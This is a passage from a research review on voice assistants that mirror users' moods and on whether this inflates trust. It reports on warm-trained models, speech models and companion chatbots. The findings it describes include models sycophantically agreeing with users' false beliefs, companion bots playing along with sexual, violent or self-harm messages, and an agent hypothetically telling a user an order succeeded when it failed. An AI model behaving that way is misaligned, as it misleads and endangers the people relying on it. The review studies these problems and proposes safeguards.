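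This experiment measures reliance but not overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer. That may partly explain why its result differs from the quiz's. In the quiz, people who looked up an answer often found sources that contradicted the chatbot, and a friendly manner may matter most when someone has to choose between conflicting answers. Another possible reason is that the flood decision had no consequences for the participants. There may also be little difference to explain, since both estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with the same small effect.

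### Preferring the worse adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues had 64 participants each play an investor with particular needs, such as one who wanted steady dividends from established companies. Participants discussed several companies with an AI adviser and rated each as an investment. A financial expert had already scored how well the companies met those needs, so the team could compare the participants' rankings with the expert's.

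Some participants compared two advisers, one instructed to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be reserved and conscientious. They preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and reported more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice.

This result casts doubt on the hope that users will notice poor advice and trust it less. But the instructions for the extroverted adviser also made it low in conscientiousness, so carelessness rather than friendliness may explain its bad advice. Emotional trust is also different from following the advice, as the flood experiment showed.

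The study also differs from the quiz in that the financial adviser's personality affected its advice, whereas the quiz's warm and neutral chatbots gave the same answers.

### Models that became less accurate when they became warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer manner makes a model less reliable. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, making the style warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

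The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average in the main analysis is 7.4.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In their example, a user who is "feeling down about everything lately" says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

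| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness did not widen the gap significantly, but sadness did, perhaps because people often soften the truth for someone who is sad, and models are trained on what people write.

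To check whether training itself caused the errors, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models still did well on most general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to raise errors, but less consistently.

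The team trained these models to be warm with every user, so none of them mirrored a user's mood. The users expressed sadness in typed words, and a kind reply to a sad message is different from a sad reply. The study shows that a warmer style can reduce accuracy, and that the loss is larger when a user is sad, but a model that copied the user's sadness might behave differently.

A voice assistant's design determines whether it could lose accuracy in the same way. The older systems that Levitan and Gálvez built choose the words of a reply before adjusting the voice, so matching the user's pitch cannot make the answer less accurate. In a speech-to-speech model, the same network may produce both the words and the tone, so training that changes one could change the other. An assistant that gets its facts from a separate model would have a risk somewhere in between, because the model that speaks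 could still soften those facts.

### A dispute about the cause

Researchers disagree about whether warmth causes the errors. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the decline comes from training a model on casual conversations and then testing it on exam-style questions. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations. They also trained one set of models on the original replies, with no change of tone, a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues had not run.

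The table averages the published accuracy scores on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, covering trivia, misconceptions and medicine.

| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

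Accuracy fell about as much without the warm tone as with it. This seriously challenges the claim that warmth is the cause, but it does not explain why cold training on the same kind of conversations did so little harm. Model size may be part of the explanation, since small models may forget more whatever the tone of the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models, and only the smallest model in their Oxford study lost general knowledge. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026) fits this explanation, reporting that training made its models warmer and slightly lowered their scores on general knowledge.

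Some of Shi and colleagues' results also count against their title. They ran a second round of training with data that resembled the tests, and accuracy mostly did not fall. But warm training lowered all three models' honesty scores, which measure whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. All three models scored higher on honesty when the training data used a warm tone only for emotional support than when it was warm throughout.

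Their test of instructions involved no training, so the dispute about training data does not apply to it. When they told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it did better on trivia than under any other instruction. But Llama did better at mathematics when told to be warm in every reply, so the effect varies with the model and the task.

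Shi and colleagues also tested factual questions accompanied by sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks. Emotional remarks made the models more honest under pressure in all six comparisons, which seems to conflict with the idea that models tell upset people what they want to hear. But accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of the six. The untrained Llama model dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering. If the woman asking about the cold remedy typed her question in a panic, a model like this might tell her nothing false but leave her question unanswered.

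Both teams used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. It is unknown whether the effect exists in current assistants or how large it would be.

### Emotional speakers and speech models

Speech models also give in to users who are wrong. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) built a test of 4,319 spoken or audio-based questions. They recorded a model's first answer, then challenged it, for instance by asking "Are you sure?", rejecting the answer or suggesting a different one. They counted how often the model abandoned a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

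False assumptions in a request did the most damage on average. For example, a user might ask the model to analyse a recording "about" something that was not in it, and the model would often go along. When models abandoned right answers after a user had suggested or assumed a wrong one, they switched to the user's answer more than 60% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of model and test.

The team varied background noise and how fast the user spoke, but not the user's emotion. Speech that software has sped up by half does not sound like a frightened person. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the level of certainty users express measurably affects a model's sycophancy. A confident tone of voice might have the same effect, although certainty is easier for a model to detect in words.

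*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested six audio models on speech in which the words and the tone conflicted, and found mainly that the models tended to follow the words. Their accuracy at recognizing emotion from tone alone ranged from 10% to 61%. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) states in its title that voice models detect a user's frustration without acting on it. If that holds more widely, a sad voice might affect a model's accuracy less than the typed words "I'm feeling down" do, and these models would be poor at mirroring a user's mood.

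Researchers could have actors state the same false belief in a neutral, a frightened and a sad voice, and count how often a model agrees. They could then give people the model's wrong answers as text, in an even voice and in a voice that matches their own mood, and count how many they accept in each case.

The authoritative voice that misled listeners in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not follow their mood. *The Decision to Verify* cites research by Anderl and colleagues (2024) in which people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies, when it came through a conversation instead of static text. Mirroring and plain assistants both use conversation, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of mirroring.

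### When acceptance rises and accuracy falls

If a friendly manner made users more accepting and answers less accurate at the same time, the damage would be greater than the sum of the two effects. The number of wrong answers a person accepts is:

wrong answers accepted = number of wrong answers × share of wrong answers accepted

The table uses the same hypothetical user as earlier, who trusts readily. This user accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones when the assistant speaks in a plain voice, and 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones when it mirrors the user's mood. The table also includes a hypothetical drop in the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 68%, about the size of the gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found with sad users.

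| Invented case | Assistant right | Calibration gap | Discrimination | Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 80% | +0.06 | 0.20 | 14 |
| User more accepting | 80% | +0.13 | 0.10 | 17 |
| Assistant less accurate | 68% | +0.16 | 0.20 | 22 |
| Both | 68% | +0.24 | 0.10 | 27 |

Greater acceptance alone adds 3 wrong answers per hundred, and lower accuracy alone adds 8. Together they add 13, because the user accepts a larger share of a larger number of errors. Lower accuracy does not change how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, so a study that measured only that ability would miss the loss of accuracy. A study that used the same prepared answers for both versions of an assistant, as the quiz did, also cannot detect it.

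Even if the assistant's accuracy fell to 68% when it mirrored the user's mood, the invented sceptic would still make fewer mistakes with it, 28 per hundred answers compared with 42 with the plain voice.

These sums assume that people treat the extra errors like any others, but sycophantic errors are probably harder to catch. If the woman says she is sure the cold remedy is harmless and the assistant wrongly agrees, she has little reason to ring a pharmacist. Sycophancy seems to be common. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more than other models and rated them as less biased.

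## Evidence from everyday use of voice assistants and companions

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an afternoon, but people may talk to the same assistant or companion app every day for months. Researchers have studied longer use with a four-week trial, records of real conversations and surveys. Most of this work is about loneliness and attachment, and less is about whether people believe what the machine tells them.

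### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They asked some people to discuss personal subjects, such as a treasured memory, and others to discuss practical ones, such as budgeting, and let the rest choose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence, and problematic use, which means signs of addiction such as preoccupation and loss of control.

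In the current version of their paper, revised in October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of text, neutral voice or engaging voice. The first version, from March 2025, was more favourable to voice. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) summarise those earlier results in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's account of the same project. After adjustment for time spent using ChatGPT, users of either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users. But people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than text users.

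Adjusting for usage can undo the benefit of random assignment. The groups were alike at the start, but each person then chose how long to talk. If the engaging voice led lonely people to talk longer and text did not, its heavy users would be lonelier than the heavy users of text, and comparing them would partly measure how lonely they already were. Among the tenth of participants with the highest usage, the largest group had been assigned the engaging voice with no set topic.

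This null result is more informative than most in this field because each mode had about 327 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. However, only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished the study, and people assigned to voice could also type, which would have made the groups more alike. The two voices also differed in overall personality, so even a clear effect would not have shown how much mirroring contributed.

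Over the four weeks, participants on average became less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Heavier users tended to do worse on all four measures. The correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and change in socialising was −0.217, so usage accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Even this link may not be an effect of the chatbot, since people whose social lives were already shrinking might turn to ChatGPT more.

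Before-and-after comparisons can also be misleading. People who began with little social contact tended to have more by the end, although they used ChatGPT slightly more than others. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean. A very low first score often reflects a bad week as well as lasting loneliness, so the next score tends to be higher whatever happens in between. A company that reported an improvement among its loneliest users after a month would need to rule this out.

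Fang and colleagues also found that people with higher trust in the chatbot tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. This does not show that they accepted more wrong answers, because none of the four main outcomes measured that. The dependence scale includes intense longing and loss of autonomy, but someone could badly miss ChatGPT when it was offline and still check what it said about medicines. It is also uncertain whether trust leads to dependence, because people may come to trust a chatbot they already depend on.

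### What OpenAI's labels can detect

Phang and colleagues also analysed over 3 million real ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. A language model checked for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. One of the checks is for mirroring by the assistant, which sounds like the measurement that research on this question lacks.

The mirroring label covers much less than the word usually means. The model read transcripts even when people had spoken, so it might detect an assistant echoing a user's worried words but not one matching a worried voice. It analysed only English conversations. It first checked for broad themes (loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence), then checked for a finer sign, such as mirroring, only if it had found a theme linked to that sign. If it had found none of these themes in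 the woman's question about the cold remedy, it would have recorded no mirroring, even if the reply had mirrored her mood. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sometimes wrong and treat them as a rough description of how people use ChatGPT.

In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most labels for signs of emotion came up three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

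The same sample included both ChatGPT's older voice mode, which worked from a transcript, and the newer one, which took in sound directly. The labels were slightly more common in the older mode, which suggests that responding to tone does not make conversations much more emotional. This evidence is weak, because the newer mode had just come out and people may not have been used to it. Similarly, in the trial, the engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but what people said back did not clearly change.

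To see how use changed, OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice for three months. For most labels, the typical heavy user showed the labelled sign in fewer than 1% of conversations, but a small number of people showed it in more than half. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the rates stayed level or fell for most people and rose for a minority. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible. Any harm in so small a group could easily go undetected in an average over all users, including the averages in the trial.

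### Companion chats on Reddit

Companion apps, which companies sell as friends or romantic partners, are probably the chatbots most likely to mirror emotion. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, tested for mirroring using chat screenshots that people had posted on Reddit between January 2022 and December 2023. Software converted the images to text, and the team kept 17,822 conversations in which the user had expressed a strong emotion. A program then scored each message for eight emotions, including joy, love, sadness, fear and anger.

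This mirroring occurred through text alone. The chatbots tended to reply with the emotion the user had just shown, for all eight emotions. The association was real but modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 after strongly emotional messages. To check that the two sides did not match by chance, the team paired users with chatbots from other people's conversations. The emotions expressed in the real pairs moved together more closely, by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

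The chatbots copied emotions selectively, much as Hess and Fischer's account of human mimicry would predict. Averaged over a conversation, they expressed more love, optimism and joy than their users, slightly more fear, about as much sadness, and less anger and disgust. A sad message also made an optimistic reply more likely, which looks more like an attempt to comfort the user than mimicry.

Chu and colleagues found that the chatbots matched users' linguistic style (their use of small words such as pronouns and articles) no more at emotional moments than at other times (p = 0.39). They say that the chatbots did not match users' style, but the test does not establish this, because a chatbot that matched its user's style constantly would produce the same result.

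A program that scores words can also misclassify other kinds of replies as mirroring. "I'm so sorry, that sounds heartbreaking" may score as sad even though it is meant to console. Much of the material was role-play, so a frightened reply to a frightened message may be the next line of a horror story. The conversations averaged about six messages, too few to show how a relationship develops, and people presumably posted the exchanges they found striking. The newest conversations are about three years old.

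More troubling, when users wrote sexual or violent messages, the chatbots played along or flirted 60% to 70% of the time and refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. For self-harm, polite refusals rose only to 12%. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4.1 classified the replies, and it matched human judges just 61% of the time. Chu and colleagues call the pattern "emotional sycophancy", a term that doesn't distinguish mirroring a user's mood from agreeing with the user.

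The shuffled pairs show that the chatbots followed their own users, but the data include no comparison group whose companions ignored their mood. The study therefore can't show whether mirroring made users more attached, let alone whether they believed more of what the chatbot told them. Chu and colleagues call for controlled studies that use full chat histories over long periods.

### Surveys and the problem of mediation

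Surveys can capture beliefs that logs don't record. The University of Kansas study surveyed 277 users and linked humanlike assistants to enjoyment, and enjoyment to lower perceived security risk. Andrew Chen and his team also found that people who enjoyed their assistant more were less inclined to stop using it. Once the analysis accounted for enjoyment, humanlikeness had little direct link with perceived risk, a pattern researchers call mediation. Chen interprets this to mean that people who feel comfortable "kind of forget about" the technology behind the voice.

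That may be right, but a mediation analysis of survey answers doesn't establish it. The analysis starts from an assumed order of causes and estimates how strong each link would be if that order were correct. Other orders can fit the same answers equally well. In an invented, simplified example, humanlikeness has a correlation of 0.5 with enjoyment, and enjoyment has a correlation of −0.4 with perceived risk. If enjoyment fully explains the link between humanlikeness and perceived risk, their correlation is 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2. The table shows three explanations that all predict this correlation.

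| What causes what | Predicted correlation between humanlikeness and perceived risk | Would a more humanlike voice make people worry less? |
|---|---|---|
| A humanlike voice makes the assistant enjoyable, and enjoyment reduces worry | −0.2 | Yes |
| People who worry less enjoy the assistant more, and enjoyment makes it seem more humanlike | −0.2 | No |
| People who enjoy the assistant for its usefulness rate it as both more humanlike and safer | −0.2 | No |

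A larger survey would estimate the correlations more precisely but wouldn't show which row is true. Randomly assigning people different voices would show whether the voice affects enjoyment and worry, but not whether enjoyment causes the change in worry. Even long experiments have this problem. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to conditions and examined whether seeing a chatbot as humanlike mediated its social effects. Researchers can decide who gets a chatbot but not how humanlike each person finds it, and people who find it more humanlike may differ from the rest in other ways.

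The Kansas study also covers humanlike design in general, including appearance and personality, so it provides little evidence about mirroring in particular. A lower perceived risk is not necessarily a mistake, since some users may have overestimated the danger to begin with.

Nickels (2026), in *New research reveals Australians' concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI*, describes an Australian pilot survey of 61 people, which Phoebe Matich led. Attitudes to synthetic voices were largely negative, and many participants said they had felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised that a voice they had heard was artificial. They minded synthetic voices more in factual content than in fiction or lifestyle programmes.

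The two surveys don't conflict, because the Australian one asked about voices in the media, where people had expected a human. Someone who opens an assistant knows they are talking to a machine. The Australian answers may be more relevant to users who assume the voice's sympathy is a response to their troubles and then discover that it is mirroring their mood. But this is only a possibility, because the 61 respondents don't represent the population.

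### How often people visibly check

Records of ordinary conversations give some idea of how readily people question an answer. Biswas and Lin found 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The study did not establish how many of the answers deserved to be questioned. The logs also don't record checks made outside the conversation, so a user who phoned a pharmacist without mentioning it would count as having accepted the answer.

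About 32% of the chatbots' answers referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address. These conversations were all in text, where a reader can reread a claim or click a link. Someone listening to an answer while driving can do neither, and has to rely more on how it sounds.

Users questioned answers mainly in certain conversations. After Biswas and Lin controlled for differences between conversations and the order of exchanges, a user who had just questioned an answer was only slightly more likely to question the next one. If the same holds for voice, catching one mistake may not make people much more watchful for the rest of the conversation.

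### When the assistant can act for the user

When an assistant can place orders or send messages, rather than only answer questions, it takes over part of the user's decision about what to do. In their November 2026 review, Xu and colleagues argue that developers are combining speech, memory and tools faster than anyone is observing what the combined systems do. The tests they discuss mostly score separate abilities, such as choosing the right tool or noticing that a speaker has finished. LongMemEval, one of the tests of memory across several sessions, uses text rather than speech. None of these scores would measure how a person's willingness to delegate changes over months, for instance after fifty correct orders and one bad one.

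Xu and colleagues use "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation of speech becomes a plan, a stored fact or a request the system can carry out. Suppose the woman says, "Order the same cold remedy again, no, wait, let me ask the pharmacist." A system that starts work before she finishes may already have placed the order. A voice that matched her hurried speech could plausibly make this worse by leaving her less time to change her mind, but a fast voice might instead alarm her and make her stop to think.

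What counts as reliance also changes when an assistant acts on the user's behalf. A researcher can count how many of an assistant's answers a user accepts, but a user may give permission for purchases only once, on a day when the assistant seems especially understanding, and that permission may cover a hundred later purchases. The calibration gap and discrimination would then depend on that one decision and on whether the user ever looks at the results.

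It can be hard to check whether an assistant has done what a user wanted. Xu and colleagues distinguish between choosing a tool, running it, changing something in the outside world, and achieving the user's goal. An assistant could choose a pharmacy's ordering service and send a woman's order, but she might still not get her medicine because the payment failed. If the assistant then told her that everything was sorted, in a relieved voice that matched her own relief, she would have no reason to check. Its reliability therefore depends partly on whether it reports its own actions correctly, which a test of factual questions doesn't measure.

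When an assistant sends messages for a user, mirroring the user's mood can also affect the recipient, who never agreed to it. If an angry user asked it to reply to a colleague, the assistant might write and send an angry message. The companions in the Reddit data toned anger down, but they were replying to the angry person rather than writing to someone else for them.

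## Design measures that could keep trust in line with reliability

Developers have several options for keeping the benefits of a mirroring voice without inflating trust. They could match how confident the voice sounds to how likely the system is to be right. The system could prompt users to check its answers when they rely on it too much, or respond to strong emotion in a steadier tone. Developers could also limit what the voice copies and when, or tell users about the mirroring and let them turn it off.

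Researchers have tried two design measures with voices that adjust to the user's: answering shouts more quietly and mirroring only some features of speech. Neither test measured whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. The evidence on uncertain-sounding voices and prompts to check answers comes from systems that didn't mirror users. Switching mirroring off for risky subjects and telling users about the mirroring seem to be only proposals so far.

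### Sounding as sure as the system should be

Listeners judge how certain a speaker is partly from prosody, and this affects whether they believe what they hear. In *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, hesitations changed people's judgements of whether sentences were true. A second experiment suggested that listeners were reasoning about the speaker's certainty, not just finding the sentence harder to follow. Fluent sentences with a rising, uncertain intonation had a similar effect. So if an assistant that was only 60% sure about the cold remedy sounded doubtful, the woman might be more likely to ring a pharmacist.

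Hesitant speech meant as a warning can also fail to lower trust. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, by Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), people and a speech agent took turns describing pictures for the other to identify. The agent began its descriptions with "uh, um" for 26 people and spoke fluently for 30. The two groups' ratings of its competence and dependability started out similar, but after the task they had fallen only for the fluent agent. However, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely note in *Pardon my disfluency* that other research has shown hesitations to harm judgements of speakers.

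The participants in the picture task received no feedback on their choices, so they couldn't learn whether an "um" meant anything. A signal that predicts errors works better. In *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues (2016) taught some participants that a robot's gestures came before poor performance, while others saw gestures that predicted nothing. People who had learned the link stepped in straight after a warning gesture. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy and reliable, so accurate warnings need not reduce users' trust.

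A system can give accurate warnings only if it can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models reported 94% confidence on average, however good their explanations were. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default but improved with explicit instructions or further training. Commercial pressure may discourage such training, because human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

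In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The researchers multiplied reliance rates by how often each model worded a wrong answer confidently to estimate the risk of someone relying on such an answer. The estimated risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for a small Llama model. Both models are now old, but the calculation would work for any system.

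An assistant also can't use pitch and speed to match the user's mood and show the system's confidence at the same time. If it copied a frightened woman's rising, shaky voice, it might sound unsure of an answer that was almost certainly right. The simplest solution is to have the assistant express doubt in words. Biswas and Lin offer slight support for this from real text conversations. Of the eleven features of answers they studied, only expressions of uncertainty were linked more with users checking an answer than with users disputing it. The link was small and may not be causal.

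### Prompting users when they rely too much

A permanent display of a system's reliability is easy to ignore. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings that appeared only when someone seemed to be relying on a machine too much. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, either let it check for potholes or checked a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time before a thunderstorm began and 50% of the time afterward. An indicator on the screen showed the drop.

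The software had information that people could now do better than the drone. It warned anyone who chose the drone after also choosing it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The warning was a red sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| During the storm | Share of inspections people did themselves | Correct reports |
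|---|---|---|
| Reliability indicator only | 22% | 60% |
| Indicator and red sign | 37% | 62% |
| Indicator and cartoon drone | 37% | 62% |
| Indicator and falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Indicator and written message | 63% | 72% |

Only the written message produced significantly more manual inspection than the indicator alone. It also made people working with the drone better at telling potholes from clear road. The differences in correct reports were not significant (p = 0.18), but they are close to what the extra manual inspection should produce. People's own inspections were right about 86% of the time in the storm, so doing 63% of inspections by hand should give roughly 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50 = 73% correct, and doing 22% by hand should give 58%. The study was probably too small to confirm the gain, since only 116 of its 194 participants got far enough to be included.

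Of these warnings, the tone is the closest to something a voice assistant could use, but it may have been hard to notice over the thunder. The message that worked best was text. It is unknown whether a spoken sentence would work as well, particularly in a voice that also matched the user's mood.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested interventions based on how much people said they trusted an AI. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, learned the right answer and then rated their trust out of 10. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they went on to accept it 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. Some participants also saw reasons why the AI might be mistaken when their trust rose above 8, which cut overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23% across three versions of the experiment.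 A forced ten-second pause before the final decision also helped in a test with science questions.

Showing the counter-arguments every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI it left high-trust users worse off than no intervention did. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constant cues also add to people's workload. It describes a method called Pred-RC, which predicts how a person would behave with and without a cue before deciding whether to give one.

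To time warnings well, the system has to know how much the user trusts it. Few people would rate their trust after every question at home, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it accurately from behaviour alone. A voice assistant could also use the user's speech. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020) reports that software could tell from people's speech, with up to 76% accuracy, whether they were talking to a reliable or an unreliable assistant. That is promising, but even in a controlled setting the software was at best wrong about one time in four. A mirroring voice might also change how users speak and make the software less accurate.

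*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot that estimates the user's trust from ratings and accepted answers, and its own trustworthiness from evidence that a human observer enters. It intervenes when the two differ by more than a set threshold. In 15 sessions, it responded to overtrust with explanations, although corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred. The thresholds were stricter for riskier subjects, but the chatbot's responses did not vary with risk as intended. Because the observer's judgements determined the trustworthiness score, a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that anyone made a better decision.

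### Answering strong emotion with a steadier voice

People also adjust their speech to machines, so a system can try to lead users instead of following them. In *Prosodic entrainment in an information-driven dialog system*, Fandrianto and Eskenazi (2012) tested three strategies based on this idea with callers who shouted or over-pronounced their words, both of which make speech harder for software to recognise. According to Gálvez and colleagues, in one strategy the system moved away from the caller's style, speaking more quietly to those who shouted and faster to those who over-pronounced. All three changed how callers spoke more than doing nothing did, and shouting was easier to change than over-pronunciation.

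A voice assistant or robot could plausibly lead the user in loudness. In *The effect of soft, modal and loud voice levels on entrainment* (Székely, Keane and Carson-Berndsen, 2015), a helper kept to a soft, normal or loud voice throughout a conversation, and the level affected how the other speaker adapted.

Fandrianto and Eskenazi were trying to improve speech recognition rather than change trust, but their result bears on keeping trust in line with reliability. A caller who stops shouting is easier to understand and so more likely to get a right answer. Mirroring the shout would have kept recognition poor. The system's steadier voice makes it more reliable, so some extra trust would be deserved.

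But a developer who makes an assistant respond to panic in a steady voice, instead of copying the panic, may replace one unearned reason for trust with another. A frightened person may hear the steady voice as cold or authoritative, and an authoritative tone led listeners to choose false answers in the Mandarin experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The Slovak players also followed the owl whose voice diverged from theirs more often than the one whose voice matched.

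### Limiting what the voice copies, and when

A developer could let the assistant match a user's pace and loudness but not their pitch, facial expression or emotional wording. The assistant would still reply slowly to a slow speaker and quietly to someone whispering beside a sleeping child, but it would show less of the apparent sympathy that users might mistake for good judgement.

Copying only a user's pace and loudness may still affect trust. In the Buenos Aires card game, which roughly tested this limit, players tended to stay with an adviser after it matched their loudness and to leave after it matched their pitch. Both effects might be chance.

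Switching mirroring off for medical, financial and safety advice has a clearer rationale. It removes the cue where a wrong answer could do the most harm and keeps it for small talk. But a request for advice can also be emotional. A woman asking about her father's tablets wants a fact and is also frightened, and a voice that went flat halfway through might alarm her more than the question did. Sceptics who already ignore good medical advice might also ignore more of it. With a speech-to-speech model, developers would need a separate control for mirroring, like Google's affective dialog setting.

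### Telling users and letting them turn it off

Telling users that a device mirrors their mood should weaken the effect if they take a matched voice as a sign of goodwill, but it may do little if they respond to similarity without noticing it. In the 2005 campus-security experiment, students knew the figure was artificial and were still persuaded by it, though nobody had told them that it copied them.

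Most experiments on copying avatars removed the people who noticed the copying, so they offer little evidence on whether telling users about it would help. A fair test would be to tell half the users that the voice follows their mood and compare how many wrong answers each half accepts. In the drone experiment, a permanent reliability display barely changed behaviour, which gives some reason to doubt notices that people see once or all the time. A short reminder before a medical answer seems more promising than a line in the settings menu. The law may require some disclosure anyway, but that wouldn't show that disclosure improves anyone's decisions.

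An off switch for mirroring is easy to add and lets people who dislike being copied, like the two participants in Microsoft's study, avoid it. But it is a weak protection against overreliance, because the users most inclined to believe a sympathetic voice may be the least inclined to turn the mirroring off.

### The case for keeping mirroring

Some benefits of mirroring don't depend on the user believing a factual claim. Raffard and colleagues found that people felt more comfortable with a figure that copied their movements, and comfort may be most of what someone wants from a companion late at night. People may also say more to a partner who copies them, as the sellers in the petrol-station negotiation did, and an assistant can give a better answer when a patient tells it about all their medicines. The evidence that mirroring makes people disclose more to machines is weaker, since matching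 emotions did not make the Turin students reveal more overall.

The evidence that mirroring helps learning is stronger. In one experiment, pupils learned more from teaching a robot that matched their pitch and also spoke socially. Gálvez and colleagues describe another in which a robot synchronised its pitch and loudness with children's. Children who met the synchronised version first were more engaged than the others. In *Prosodic Entrainment and Tutoring Dialogue Success*, Thomason, Nguyen and Litman found links between learning and how students' voices matched a computer tutor's. But the students did the matching, and keen students may both match more and learn more.

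Mirroring could also make assistants usable for people who struggle with machines, such as someone who speaks slowly and loses track of quick replies. The argument is sensible but has little evidence behind it, and a fixed slow setting might work just as well.

The most serious argument for mirroring is that people sometimes trust good advice too little. When their trust was low, the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment rejected 68% of the correct AI diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise. Mirroring could prevent harm by making doctors more willing to accept correct diagnoses, but it would also make them more willing to accept wrong ones. An alternative is to show explanations that support the AI's advice only when trust is low, which cut underreliance by 13% to 31%. An explanation gives a doctor something to evaluate, which a matched tone does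 not. The case for mirroring is therefore stronger in comforting and tutoring than as a remedy for distrust of medical advice.

### A test to run before release

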